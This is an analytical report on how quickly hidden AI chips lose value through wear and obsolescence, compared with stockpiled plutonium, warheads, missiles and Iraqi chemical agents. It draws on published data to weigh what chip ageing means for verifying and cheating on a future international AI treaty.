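# How fast hidden AI chips lose their value compared with weapons stockpiles, and what that means for treaty cheating

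## What a cheating state might hide, and why its lifetime matters

A state that cheats on an arms agreement usually has something physical to hide. Under a nuclear agreement, it might be a few kilograms of plutonium in a vault. Under an agreement to limit artificial intelligence (AI), it might be a hall of AI chips, the specialised processors that developers use to build and run AI systems. If inspectors find neither, the plutonium will still be bomb material ten years later. The chips will be harder to value, because some will have failed and the rest will still work but be several generations behind what everyone else is buying.

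If hidden chips lose their value quickly, a state gains little by hiding them before an AI agreement takes effect, and inspectors can worry less about any they missed in the first months. Inspectors would have more reason to watch for smuggled replacements, or for a state that uses its secret chips immediately. If hidden chips keep their value, one early failure to find them remains a problem for decades.

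No treaty on AI chips exists, so all the evidence about how a state would cheat on one is indirect. It comes from how weapons and commercial chips age, from states that broke other treaties, from smuggling around export controls, and from models and expert guesses.

### Why inspectors would count chips

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor designed to do very large numbers of simple calculations at the same time. Training an AI model consists mostly of such calculations. The system processes a huge body of text or images in batches and, after each batch, slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes large training runs as using hundreds or thousands of accelerators, connected by fast links, for weeks or months and making thousands or millions of adjustments.

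A single chip is too slow to train a large AI model, as a rough calculation shows. Compute means calculating capacity, measured in operations per second for a stock of chips and in total operations (FLOP) for a training run. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in practice, one H100 would need about 1,600 years to train GPT-4, and 10,000 would need about two months. Because chips differ so much, analysts often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would do the same work.

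This need for hardware makes control conceivable, because chips are physical objects, while data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists four properties that make chips useful to governments trying to control AI: large installations are detectable, suppliers can deny chips to a buyer, the chips' capacity is measurable, and very few companies can make them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that states treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium.

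Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, separate two jobs for inspectors: checking declared compute, meaning chips that a state has reported and opened to inspection, and searching for hidden data centres and large scattered collections of chips. The search looks difficult because a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 AI chips and then combine several distant clusters in one training run, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). But the state would first need the chips, so the same paper favours tracking chips from the factory onwards over looking for suspicious buildings.

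### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Nuclear inspectors already work by counting materials. Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks compliance with the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, concentrates on uranium and plutonium because getting weapon-usable material is the hardest step towards a bomb, while design and assembly are relatively simple. The materials are also rare and radioactive, which makes them unusually easy to track. States declare how much they hold and where, and inspectors check these accounts on site.

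Baker thinks verified accounts of high-end chips could serve an AI treaty in a similar way, and he sees other parallels. Both technologies have legitimate uses, so possession alone proves little. Inspections in either field involve commercial and military secrets, and they have to cover companies as well as governments. A state might also come to value cheating so highly that it would put major resources into hiding it.

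Some differences between AI chips and nuclear weapons programmes favour the cheater. Centrifuges that enrich uranium scatter distinctive particles, which inspectors can collect by wiping surfaces with a cloth. Baker knows of no obvious counterpart for AI. Inspectors may also have to establish what a chip has been calculating, and nuclear arms control offers no model for doing that. But the supply chain for advanced chips is far more concentrated, which works against the cheater. Sastry and colleagues count between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control, whereas some steps in chipmaking depend on a single company.

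Baker's history also contains a warning about secret stocks. The IAEA's earlier inspections focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. But other governments discovered the weapons programmes behind these facilities, or the states gave them up, before any produced a bomb.

Baker's lists of similarities and differences don't mention the lifetime of the thing being counted. That omission hardly matters for plutonium, but it might matter a good deal for chips. The uranium analogy needs some care because, as Sastry and colleagues point out, a chip corresponds to a centrifuge, where the process happens, and a data centre to an enrichment plant. This suggests that a data centre holds machinery for making a product, while a weapons vault holds the finished product.

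The finished product in AI is the trained model, which keeps its original capabilities even if newer models surpass it. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) puts the weights of the top openly available models at around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. He adds that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the most common type of AI chip) to train and only a few to run. So a cheater whose chips last just long enough for one successful training run ends up with a model that is very easy to hide and keep.

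### Hoarding, steady buying and breakout

The simplest way to cheat is to build a hoard, a secret stock of chips or weapons that a state acquires once, usually before an agreement starts. Barnett considers this a real possibility for AI, since states that expect a ban might stockpile compute to keep some of it outside the monitoring. Buying early helps the state because no one yet has the right to inspect.

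Continuous covert procurement means repeatedly buying or making new items in secret to replace and enlarge the hidden stock. This keeps the stock modern, but every shipment gives investigators another chance to detect it, and the state has to run that risk year after year.

In a breakout, a state races to acquire the forbidden capability before others can respond. Nuclear specialists measure the danger by "breakout time", which Sastry and colleagues define as the minimum time a state needs to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon. The nearest equivalent for AI would be preparation time plus the length of the decisive training run, which is about two months in the GPT-4 example. The state could use hidden chips or expel the inspectors and take over its declared ones.

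Hoarding, smuggling and breakout overlap in practice, since a state can add to a hoard through smugglers and later use it for a breakout. But how fast chips lose value matters more to a state that plans to hoard them for ten years than to one that plans a breakout next spring, because the hoarded chips must still be useful after ten years.

### What it means for a chip to lose its worth

Chips can age in two ways. They wear out when the chip, its memory or supporting parts physically fail, and they become obsolete when newer chips do more per dollar or per watt, even if the old ones still work. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* makes this distinction and attributes physical failure to heat and electrical stress. A chip stored switched off should avoid most of that stress, but it still becomes obsolete as newer chips improve. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements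 About AI Development*, performance per watt has been rising by a factor of about 1.6 a year. If that continued for ten years, a new chip would do roughly 110 times as much work with the same electricity.

Algorithmic progress is a separate process that makes hidden chips more useful over time, because better methods let the same compute produce a more capable model. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, the run that took two months in the hall of 10,000 H100s would take about two days on the same chips three years later. The hoarder would need to obtain the new methods through open publication, espionage or his own researchers.

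Over those three years, then, the hall's absolute value, meaning what it can do regardless of what rivals hold, has risen in this example. But its relative value, meaning its compute as a fraction of what rivals hold, may have collapsed. Belfield reports a projection in which the largest training run of 2030 could need 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4 and a data centre with tens of millions of H100e. The 10,000 hidden chips would equal at most 0.1% of that data centre. Better algorithms don't restore the hall's relative value, because rivals can use them too.

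### The claim, and what it assumes

The claim to be tested is that hidden chips lose their value, so hoarding them is not worthwhile. Belfield comes close to this claim when he writes that "state-of-the-art chips are hard to stockpile", since earlier generations go out of date within years or even months and companies have to keep buying to compete. He was writing about a proposed agreement to withhold chips from states that refuse oversight, so applying his point to treaty cheating is an inference.

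In the strongest version of the argument, a state that hides chips on the day an agreement starts has a fixed stock. Some of the chips wear out and the rest become obsolete, so the stock makes up a smaller share of the world's compute every year. Replacing the lost capacity would require new purchases, which could expose the scheme. The state must keep the chips hidden and risk discovery, even though they may be nearly useless by the time it wants them. A state with hidden plutonium doesn't have this problem. If the argument is right, inspectors who missed the chips could be patient, because the chips would matter less over time. Shavit makes a milder version of the point about the hundreds of thousands of chips that companies had already sold by 2023, many of which governments might never locate. He thought their importance "may gradually decrease with Moore's Law", the long-running trend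 towards denser and cheaper chips. He also conceded that these chips limit how small a training run inspectors could reliably detect.

The claim holds only if chips age fast. How fast they age is uncertain even in commercial use. Fortune (2025) reported that investors worried the largest data-centre operators were not accounting correctly for depreciation. A commercial lifetime is also an uncertain guide to a military one. A company retires a working chip when a newer one would earn more from the same power supply, but a secret state programme doesn't have to turn a profit and might run the old chip until it breaks.

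The argument also assumes that rivals keep advancing, as they have so far, since a chip becomes obsolete only if somebody has a better one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts AI's rapid progress with nuclear weapons, which evolved over decades, and notes that the state of the art may move while diplomats are still negotiating. But the assumption is weakest under the strictest agreements, which might be designed to stop this progress. Under the regime that Barnett analyses, states would ban training above a set amount of compute and restrict research that makes models more capable, while new chips would go only to monitored data centres. Law-abiding states could then own much better chips than the cheater but be unable to use them for the forbidden training run unless they abandoned the agreement too. If a treaty also stopped the production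 of better chips, the hidden chips would no longer become obsolete, and only wear would reduce the hoard.

Lastly, the cheater has to care about relative position. The companies Belfield discusses plainly do, because they compete to sell frontier models, but a government may have a different aim. A state with a handful of nuclear warheads can deter a neighbour that has hundreds. Similarly, a state that wants one model capable of a devastating cyberattack may not mind that better models exist elsewhere. Barnett's concern about untracked chips is also about absolute capability. Even if monitors can easily track most of the world's chips, the rest may be enough for one dangerous training run. For a state with that aim, better algorithms could make a ten-year-old hoard more useful than it was when it was hidden, provided that enough of the chips still work.

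## How long fissile material, warheads, missiles and chemical agents last

The claim that hidden chips are a worse asset than hidden weapons depends on the assumption that weapons last, which is true of only some. Plutonium and uranium lose almost nothing in a human lifetime. But a working warhead needs regular maintenance, a missile needs new motors and guidance to serve for half a century, and much of the nerve agent that Iraq made in the 1980s deteriorated within a year.

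### Plutonium and uranium

Fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium that gives a bomb its explosive energy, ages by radioactive decay. Its half-life is the time it takes for half the atoms in a sample to decay into other elements. The National Isotope Development Center's *Plutonium-239 Product Information* (2021) gives a half-life of 24,110 years for plutonium-239, the main ingredient of weapons plutonium, and the centre's *Uranium-235 Product Information* (2024) gives 704 million years for uranium-235.

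The share that decays in *t* years is 1 − 2^(−*t*/*T*), where *T* is the half-life. Over 30 years, 0.086% of the plutonium decays, or less than a gram per kilogram, and about 0.000003% of the uranium, or 30 micrograms per kilogram.

Weapons plutonium contains some plutonium-241 as well as plutonium-239. The plutonium-241 makes up about 0.5% of the alloy in American weapons and decays into another metal, americium-241, with a half-life of some 14 years, according to *Pit Lifetime* (2007). Hemley, Meiron and colleagues wrote that report for JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government. Americium undergoes fission less readily than the plutonium it replaces, and it emits gamma rays. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *United States of Americium* (2023) estimates that a kilogram of fresh weapons-grade plutonium contains around 6 grams of americium after 20 years. If plutonium-241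 made up 0.5% of the metal at the start, the figure would be nearer 3 grams. A few grams are enough to raise the radiation dose for workers and complicate later processing, but the laboratory can remove them when it purifies old metal. The build-up also slows down, because more than three quarters of the plutonium-241 has gone after 30 years. *Pit Lifetime* estimates that if decay were the only kind of ageing, a weapon's plutonium would last between several hundred and over a thousand years.

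Plutonium would outlast any treaty, but a hoarder would still have to monitor its containers. Britain keeps its separated plutonium as an oxide powder, and UKNNL's *The science behind safely managing the UK's plutonium* explains that radiation and heat slowly change both the powder and the gas above it in the package.

### The plutonium core of a warhead

The plutonium in a warhead must also work as designed. Conventional explosives crush a plutonium core, called the pit, and the resulting fission explosion has to be strong enough to set off the weapon's second stage. Radioactive decay damages the metal from within. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Plutonium at 150 Years* (2012) describes how a decaying plutonium atom ejects a helium nucleus, while the uranium atom left behind recoils and knocks thousands of nearby atoms out of place. On average, each plutonium atom is displaced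 once every ten years. About 90% of the displaced atoms return to their places in a fraction of a second, but the others leave defects, and the helium gathers in tiny bubbles. Researchers worried most about void swelling, in which cavities suddenly grow once damage passes a threshold, as happens in some irradiated metals. A pit that swelled like this could lose its shape and fail.

Scientists at Livermore and Los Alamos aged plutonium artificially so that they wouldn't have to wait a century for results. They added 7.5% plutonium-238, which has a half-life of 87 years, to the normal alloy, so that radiation damage built up 16 times as fast. They kept these samples warmer than usual to speed up the metal's self-repair as well. They also tested metal from real pits that were 15 to 44 years old. By 2006 the artificially aged metal had reached an equivalent age of 65 years without significant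 changes in density or strength, and the two teams concluded that pits would last at least 85 years. Six years later the oldest artificial samples had reached an equivalent age of 150 years, and Livermore's chemists still found no void swelling. The metal had expanded slightly, at an estimated 0.25% per century, and had become stronger and more brittle.

Turning such measurements into a lifetime requires deciding how much doubt is acceptable. The laboratories compare an uncertainty, *U*, with a margin, *M*, which is the amount by which the first stage's expected performance exceeds what the second stage needs. The pit's assessed life ends when *M* falls to *U*. If ageing reduces the margin by a steady, well-understood amount *S* each year and the uncertainty stays constant, the lifetime is (*M*₀ − *U*₀)/*S*, where *M*₀ and *U*₀ are the values for a new pit. In an invented example with a margin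 of 10 units, an uncertainty of 6 and a loss of 0.04 units a year, the assessed life is 100 years. If the uncertainty were 8, the assessed life would be 50 years, even though the plutonium would age at the same rate.

Hemley and colleagues reviewed the laboratories' work on this basis and judged that, for plutonium ageing, most types of US warhead had credible minimum lifetimes of more than 100 years and the government had clear ways to deal with the rest. Records of old underground nuclear tests, which used pits of various ages, supported this judgement because they showed no harmful ageing on a timescale of a century or less. Physics Today's *Concerns about aging plutonium drive need for new weapon cores* quotes a slightly more cautious 2008 memo from the US secretaries of energy and defense, whose best estimate of the minimum was 85 to 100 years, depending on the type of warhead.

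These numbers still rest on indirect evidence. The laboratories had mostly measured strength in slow tests at ordinary pressures, and Hemley and colleagues thought it unclear how far the results applied to a pit during an implosion. In a 2019 letter forwarded to the Senate by the agency responsible for US warheads (NNSA 2020), JASON complained that research on ageing had received too little priority. It saw no impending problem but warned that the computer codes might not be valid for old pits, and it urged the government to restart pit production quickly.

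According to the newest assessment, JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026), tests before 2010 showed no relevant degradation in plutonium as old as the stockpile's, but some ageing effects began to appear afterwards. JASON says that the changes are gradual and don't cast doubt on how weapons perform today. The public summary gives no new lifetime in years, and JASON expects updated assessments for each weapon by the 2030 fiscal year. NNSA has withheld the full study, according to Liang's *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* (2026). The estimates from 2006 to 2008 therefore remain the best public figures, and they could still be revised up or down.

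The United States wants high confidence in particular designs without testing them in nuclear explosions. A cheating state that wanted a few bombs, most of which would probably work, could accept a narrower margin. But it would lack the American archive of test data, so it might know much less about how its own pits were ageing.

### Tritium and the rest of the warhead

Other parts of a warhead don't last nearly as long as the pit. Martz and Schwartz (2003) note that modern designs rely on boosting, in which a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, goes inside the pit to strengthen the fission explosion. Tritium has a half-life of about 12 years, so 5% to 6% of it decays each year and less than a fifth is left after 30 years. The owner has to keep replacing it for as long as the warhead is supposed to work.

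A state that hid boosted warheads could store extra tritium, but the reserve would decay as fast as the tritium in the warheads. To have one gram in 30 years, it would need to store more than five grams today. Otherwise it would need a continuing source of tritium, which it would have to hide along with the warheads.

When NNSA announced the pit results in 2006, it acknowledged that high explosives and other organic materials also age and that metal parts corrode. A National Academy of Sciences panel expected most ageing problems to arise in the non-nuclear components, according to the American Physical Society. This helps the owner, because engineers can replace such components and test them without a nuclear explosion. Los Alamos National Laboratory says that designers expected the weapons to serve for only 15 to 20 years, with routine maintenance, before being replaced. The United States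 now refurbishes them instead and has reused old pits in the process. Most of the pits in its stockpile are at least 30 years old, according to *Nuclear Weapons*, by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

### Missiles

The American Minuteman III shows how long a missile can serve if its owner keeps spending money on it. GAO's *ICBM Modernization* (2025) reports that the Air Force deployed it in 1970 and planned to keep it for ten years. The Air Force still has 400 in silos. Because the replacement, Sentinel, is years late, the Air Force is considering keeping the old missile until 2050, 80 years after it entered service.

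Missiles from 1970 could not have lasted for decades without maintenance. Solid propellant is a rubbery mixture of fuel and oxidiser that fills the rocket motor. Over the decades it can harden, crack or come away from the casing. A crack gives the flame more surface to burn, which can raise the pressure until the motor bursts. The precise instruments and electronics in guidance systems drift or fail, and manufacturers eventually stop making spares. Army Recognition's *Modernized Minuteman III nuclear missiles to remain backbone of US strike* attributes the missile's long service to upgrades in guidance, propulsion and safety.

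Keeping the missile in service until 2050 would take more refurbishment. Breaking Defense (2025) cites a 2021 study by the Federation of American Scientists, which found that the extension was technologically feasible but would require replacing the solid rocket motors and guidance systems. Alabama Republican Mike Rogers called further extension "simply infeasible". The Air Force's programme office agrees with the federation that extension is feasible, and its officials told GAO that the missile was performing well. They were less sure about the equipment around it, where ordinary parts such as resistors and capacitors could degrade too far.

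Testing also uses up missiles. The Air Force launches several Minuteman IIIs a year because flights are a critical source of data on whether ageing missiles remain reliable and accurate. Parts for these tests are running short, and in 2020 the Secretary of Defense let the Air Force run fewer tests to conserve parts. A state with a secret missile force would be worse off, because it could hardly launch long-range missiles without other governments noticing. Its confidence in them would therefore fall every year, even if they were sound.

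### Chemical and biological agents

Iraq's chemical arsenal provides unusually good evidence of how long such weapons last, because UN inspectors spent years examining what remained of it. Its sarin, a nerve agent, was impure from the start and deteriorated quickly. UNMOVIC (2003), the UN commission that inspected Iraq just before the war that year, drew on Iraqi documents that earlier inspectors had found. According to those documents, the sarin's average purity was below 60% and fell below 40%, Iraq's limit for acceptable quality, some 3 to 12 months after production.

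The US Department of Defense reports that sarin in rockets Iraq had filled in 1988 had declined to about 18% purity by February 1991, when American aircraft bombed the bunker holding them. This figure is a CIA estimate, not a laboratory result. US experts consider chemical agents below 50% purity militarily ineffective, and by that standard some Iraqi sarin may have been ineffective when it was made.

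According to the Defense Department, Iraq didn't stockpile chemical munitions because they were of poor quality and had a short storage life. Iraq cut production between 1987 and 1990, then began filling rockets again in December 1990. By 9 January 1991, eight days before the air war, it had filled 8,320. Iraq had made up for the short storage life by keeping the ability to produce the weapons at short notice.

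A more competent producer could expect its sarin to last longer than Iraq's. The Defense Department blames the instability of Iraq's sarin on impurities and improper storage, and UNMOVIC thought Iraq might have learned to make a storable product by 2003.

Mustard, an oily liquid that blisters the skin and damages the lungs, lasted far better. UNMOVIC found that the mustard in artillery shells stored for at least 12 years was still of high purity. Its *A summary of Iraq's chemical and biological munitions* (2004) identifies these as ten shells from the former Muthanna weapons complex. Ten shells from one site can't establish how mustard ages in general. Iraqi records also mention many aerial bombs that leaked because the degrading agent built up pressure inside them, and The Trench's *Threat posed by Islamic State's capture of Iraq's Muthanna CW site* notes that UN inspectors reported significant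 degradation in mustard too.

The difference in shelf life changed how worried UNMOVIC was about weapons it couldn't find. Iraq had failed to account for about 4,800 rocket warheads and 12 bombs filled with sarin-type agents, which would have held some 40 tonnes of agent. UNMOVIC thought these were unlikely to still be viable. It was more concerned about 550 missing mustard shells and up to 450 mustard bombs, because some might still work. The argument about chips relies on the same reasoning for an AI agreement. UNMOVIC could reason this way because it had evidence about the quality of the missing stock.

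The same inspections reveal little about how long biological weapons last. In 2003 UNMOVIC found fragments of anthrax DNA in liquid from two Iraqi bombs, but Iraq had neutralised the contents with chemicals, so the result doesn't show how long untreated anthrax lasts in storage.

### Whether old weapons fall behind

A weapon can also lose relative value while staying in perfect condition, though this is least likely for fissile material. An older bomb still destroys just as much after a rival builds a better one, provided its owner can deliver it.

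An old arsenal can fall behind in its delivery systems. Better missile defences may stop a design that once got through, and better surveillance may find launchers before they fire. American planners seem to expect this. Military Times' *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks* (2026) describes the new Sentinel missile as significantly more capable, with a modular design that can adapt to evolving threats and technologies. That implies a fixed design would become less effective over time, but the article gives no rate. The United States still relies on the Minuteman III, which dates from 1970, and could get more out of it, since each missile carries one warhead and can hold three.

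Masks and protective suits reduce the harm chemical weapons do to prepared troops, but unprotected civilians remain about as vulnerable as before. UNMOVIC considered mustard important partly because a century of research had produced no antidote.

Weapons do lose relative value, but apparently over decades, and usually because someone has built a specific defence against them. Chips, by contrast, become obsolete because newer ones improve every year.

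Plutonium is therefore a misleading guide to how long weapons last. A state can store it with little upkeep, but a secret programme would have to keep supplying tritium, spare parts and skilled people to maintain boosted warheads and long-range missiles. A hidden data centre may be more like a missile force than a plutonium vault, since it too is complicated machinery that needs maintenance.

| Item | Lifetime | Main cause of decline | Upkeep needed |
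|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 | Half-life of 704 million years; 0.000003% lost in 30 years | Radioactive decay | Secure storage |
| Plutonium-239 | Half-life of 24,110 years; 0.086% lost in 30 years | Radioactive decay; americium also builds up in stored weapons plutonium | Sound containers; purification if americium gets in the way |
| Plutonium pits in US warheads | At least 85 to 100 years for most types | Radiation damage and changing composition | Monitoring and, eventually, replacement |
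| Tritium in boosted warheads | Half-life of about 12 years | Radioactive decay | Regular replenishment |
| Complete US warheads | 15 to 20 years as first planned; much longer with refurbishment | Ageing explosives and organic parts, corrosion | Inspection and new components |
| Minuteman III missiles | Planned for 10 years; in service since 1970 | Ageing propellant, guidance and electronics | New motors, guidance and spares; test flights |
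| Impure Iraqi sarin | Below 40% purity within 3 to 12 months | Chemical breakdown | Fresh production |
| Iraqi mustard in artillery shells | High purity after at least 12 years in the shells tested | Slow chemical breakdown | Checks for leaks |

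## How fast AI chips wear out and fall behind

Commercial data centre owners have published a good deal about how often their chips fail, but most of their figures count faults, and a faulty chip may be working again the next day. They have published much less about how many chips they threw away, which is what a state with a fixed hidden stock would need to know.

### Failures in running data centres

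The best-known failure figures come from Meta, which trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s and recorded unplanned stops over 54 days. Compute Law Blog, an unsigned website, lists 419 stops, or about one every three hours. They include 148 GPU failures and 72 failures of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside each processor. The site gives an annual failure rate of roughly 9%, which matches these counts, since 220 failures among 16,384 chips is 1.34% in 54 days, or about 9% a year.

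The 9% figure overstates the rate at which chips are destroyed, because some of those 220 faults surely didn't destroy one. The GPU failures include errors on NVLink, the connection between neighbouring chips, and technicians can sometimes clear these by restarting the machine or replacing a cheaper part. The run was also too short to show what happens to a chip in its fifth year.

The rate for the same run is higher if it also includes faults in the network and the rest of the server. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) reports that Meta attributed 78% of the interruptions to hardware, which would be about 327 of them. That is 13 or 14 hardware faults a year for every 100 chips.

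Other failure figures are much larger, mostly because they count failures across very large clusters. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a failure analysis of a 504-GPU cluster, cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would suffer a failure every 30 minutes. That works out at 17.5 failures a year per 100 chips, almost exactly the rate at which Meta's run stopped for any reason, including software faults. Such frequent failures are a serious problem for training, because the chips work in lockstep and one fault can interrupt the whole job, but they don't mean that the chips have short lives.

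Studies of other fleets broadly agree that faults are common, though they measure different things. Cui (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, used two and a half years of error records from Delta, a supercomputer with A40, A100 and H100 chips. GPU memory went more than 30 times as long between errors as the rest of the GPU hardware. The weakest part was a small control processor that Nvidia had recently added. Memory looks less reliable in Meta's run, where it caused a third of chip-related stops, but Meta counted interruptions rather than errors. Cui also estimated that larger systems would need 5% to 20% more machines than the job required, mostly to stand in for machines under repair.

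IBM has reported hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month on its AI systems, and *ReviveMoE* (2026) notes that many of these failures required repair by the vendor. The failure rate per chip depends on whether IBM's figure applies to servers or to single chips. If it applies to servers with eight chips each, and each failure disables one chip, then 3% to 7.5% of the chips fail in a year. If it applies to single chips, the annual figure is 24% to 60%, which would be hard to reconcile with Meta's experience.

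*Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* also cites failure rates that varied sevenfold over time within a single cluster of 16,000 A100s, so 54 days of data from one company may be a poor guide to a typical year elsewhere.

Part of this variation comes from bad units, which tend to fail early. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes high initial failure rates in a cluster of thousands of GPUs run by the company behind BlueLM, a Chinese language model. Machines that had failed once were more likely to fail again, even after repair, so the engineers excluded them from large training runs. *GPU Useful Life*, an anonymous set of research notes, attributes to the chip analyst Dylan Patel the claim that 15% of deployed Nvidia Blackwell GPUs have to go back to the manufacturer. The notes treat these as early failures that testing can weed out. A state planning to hide chips would want to run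 them hard for a few months first, while it could still return the bad ones.

### How many chips are lost for good

The most pessimistic estimate of wear, reported by Tom's Hardware, comes from a single unnamed Google architect, who said that data-centre GPUs last one to three years. Princeton CITP repeats the claim in more detail, saying that chips in use 60% to 70% of the time survive one or two years, and three at most.

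Fleet data don't fit this claim well. If half of all chips failed within 18 months at a steady rate, Meta would have lost more than 1,000 of its H100s during the 54 days. It recorded 220 chip and memory faults, some probably repairable. The architect could still be right if most chips failed suddenly in their second or third year, but then cloud companies could hardly have kept older models in service as long as they did.

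Ornn's *On GPU Depreciation* reports that Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, announced that it would withdraw machines with Nvidia's K80, P100 and P40 chips in August and September 2023, seven to nine years after those chips came out. Machines with the V100 were due to be withdrawn in September 2025, about seven and a half years after that chip's launch. Blockworks' *Friday charts* quotes Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, as saying in late 2025 that A100s shipped six years earlier were "still running at full utilization today".

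Ornn, which sells data on GPU prices, and Nvidia both benefit if customers believe that chips last, and neither gives the share of chips that survived. Azure may have replaced many V100s or bought some years after the launch. But the dates show that a well-equipped operator can keep a useful number of old chips running for seven years or more.

No published figure separates repaired chips from scrapped ones well enough to establish the rate of permanent loss, but 3% to 9% a year seems reasonable for chips in heavy use at a competent site. The 9% estimate treats every chip and memory fault in Meta's run as permanent, while the 3% estimate assumes that technicians could fix two out of three. The lower estimate is also close to what IBM's monthly figures imply if they count servers. After ten years, 74% of the chips would still work at a 3% annual loss, and 39% at 9%.

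### Chips in storage and sites without suppliers

All these figures come from running machines. Chips in a sealed crate should last longer, but not for ever, because moisture corrodes contacts, some capacitors deteriorate with age, and static electricity from careless handling can destroy a chip. The US Air Force has a similar worry about the ordinary electronic parts in its Minuteman launch equipment. Data-centre operators do not measure how many AI chips would fail after ten years in a dry, cool store, since idle chips earn them nothing.

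A hoarder could estimate fairly accurately how much of the stock still works by testing a sample of chips every year. Testing a chip doesn't destroy it, as a test launch destroys a missile. The owner can switch the chip on indoors, run a diagnostic program for a day and put it back.

Running the chips at a secret site would be harder than storing them. A commercial operator gets replacements for broken hardware from a supplier. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* assumes that this takes three to five days, but says the estimate may be too low for hardware in high demand. A secret site may have to wait much longer or do without. A front company could buy common parts such as fans, power supplies and cables without attracting attention, but not replacement GPU boards. A manufacturer that receives a faulty board can also check its serial number.

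A site can recover some lost capacity by moving working chips out of broken servers, so the skill of its maintenance crew could matter more than the quality of its chips. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips in 1,250 servers of eight chips each, and 9% of the chips fail in the first year. If the failures are spread at random, the chance that all eight chips in a server survive is 0.91⁸, or 47%, so 53% of the servers will contain at least one dead chip. A site that could use only complete servers would lose 53% of its capacity, while one whose technicians could move working chips between servers would lose about 9%.

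A chip failure does more damage in the newest systems, because they connect many more chips into one unit. Developers split each calculation across all the chips in a unit, so one failure can stop the others from working. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* calculates that when 0.1% of GPUs fail, 94% of the fleet remains usable if the chips are in groups of 64, compared with more than 99% in groups of eight. The paper proposes ways to work around a failed chip, so better software could recover some of this loss. Still, a hider might find older eight-chip servers easier to keep running than a modern rack.

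Losing the vendor's software updates would do less immediate harm. A program that runs today will run on the same machine in ten years if nobody changes the software around it. But the hider would have trouble using new methods, because developers write them for current chips, which calculate with shorter numbers to save time and memory. The H100 has circuits for 8-bit floating-point arithmetic and the B200 for 4-bit, while the A100 has neither. Engineers can often adapt a method to an older chip, though it runs slower, but the hider would need good engineers. He might therefore gain less from algorithmic progress than companies with new hardware do.

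A site without suppliers could plausibly lose as much as 14% of its remaining chips permanently each year. This would happen if every hardware fault in a run like Meta's, including faults in cables and network equipment, eventually left the site with one fewer working chip. At that rate, 22% of the chips would be left after ten years.

### How fast newer chips improve

Even a chip that never fails becomes obsolete. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated the performance per dollar of AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. It divided the combined peak speed of all the chips sold by their total price, adjusted for inflation, and found that performance per dollar grew about 49% a year (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%), which means it doubled about every 1.7 years.

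If a dollar buys 1.49 times as much peak speed next year, and only peak speed matters, this year's chip will then be worth 1/1.49, or 67%, of what it cost. It therefore loses 33% of its value a year to obsolescence. The ends of Epoch AI's interval give annual losses of 26% and 40%.

Performance per dollar rose only about 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. H100s hidden in early 2023 would have lost little ground for 18 months and then a great deal. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016. Over nine years, that also averages 49% a year.

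Energy efficiency has improved more slowly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compiled data on about 500 systems and fitted trends to those that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating. Between 2019 and 2025, their performance per watt rose by a factor of 1.34 a year, almost entirely because of better chips. By that measure, an old chip loses 25% of its relative worth each year. Over ten years, new machines would become about 19 times as efficient, compared with 110 times at the rate of 1.6 in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Pilz and colleagues also report a factor of 1.6, but for performance per chip, which has risen partly because new chips draw more power.

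The total performance of the leading systems rose by a factor of 2.5 a year, much faster than the chips in them improved, because owners also installed 1.6 times as many chips each year. Power use doubled annually. The biggest system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips and drew about 300 megawatts. A hidden cluster that was never expanded or upgraded would have lost 60% of its performance relative to the leader every year, mostly because rivals were spending more.

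*Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) estimates that the total capacity of the world's AI chips has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the combined computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that pace, growth in total capacity should slow towards the same rate. At these growth rates, a fixed hoard's share of world compute would shrink by 60% to 70% a year.

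How far an old chip falls behind also depends on the job. Training requires a great many calculations, so a chip's peak speed is a fair guide to how well it trains models. Running a finished model (inference) depends more on memory and on the links between chips, which Nvidia's recent designs have improved most. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, compares all the AI chips sold up to the second quarter of 2025 with all those sold up to the second quarter of 2026. Their total capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew by a factor of 4.6, while their 8-bit calculating capacity grew by a factor of 2.6.

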